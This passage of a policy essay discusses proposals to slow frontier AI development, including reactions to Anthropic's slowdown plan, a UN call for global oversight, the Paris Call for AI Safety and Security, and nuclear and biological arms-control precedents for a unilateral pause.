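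*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to Anthropic's slowdown plan. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects instead that the plan would help America's main rival.

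In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) proposed turning parts of the plan into law, including speed limits to prevent fully automated self-improvement. He still calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He therefore wants the United States to work with China on safety but keep its chip export controls.

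These two aims conflict to some extent. Export controls preserve the lead that leaves room for caution, which fits the race model well. But they may increase enmity, which makes the race more dangerous, and China has less reason to cooperate with a country that is trying to hold it back.

### The United Nations and the Paris Call

The Toda Peace Institute thinks coordination among democracies is not enough. It wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verification before the next major advance in AI, and it wants an international body with the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

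A smaller group had already signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. It included six countries, among them France and Canada, and ten companies, among them OpenAI and Anthropic. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. An agreement without the two leading countries cannot stop a race between them, though it can spread good practices.

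### Can a domestic limit come first?

Supporters of a domestic limit reply that a country that limits itself first can make an agreement easier to reach. In June 1963, for example, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Eight weeks later the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed a treaty banning such tests.

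A later case, the ban on biological weapons, is less encouraging. President Nixon gave up the weapons in 1969 without waiting for a treaty, and most countries eventually joined the convention that opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union joined too, but secretly expanded its programme. Other countries could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from far away, but they could not see what happened inside a closed laboratory. Large AI training runs are likewise easier to detect than research on new training methods.

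A domestic limit could also help a government negotiate with China. A government that cannot tell what its own AI companies are doing cannot credibly promise that they will stop. Outside evaluators and reliable records would give it something to offer, and inspectors could learn at home which checks work.

Fear might also lead rivals to keep to limits. LessWrong's overview of the older debate cites a 2009 argument by Shulman and Armstrong that general AI could be so destabilising that leaders would cooperate more than usual. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. This is plausible if both governments think they would lose control of it. But Trump's remark that whoever wins superintelligence wins suggests he expects the winner to stay in control.

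Kennedy's promise also allowed him to resume testing if the Soviet Union did. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill has no such condition. Congress could add one that would end the pause if China trained a model above an agreed size. This would reduce the harm from being wrong about China, but only if the United States detected the training run in time.
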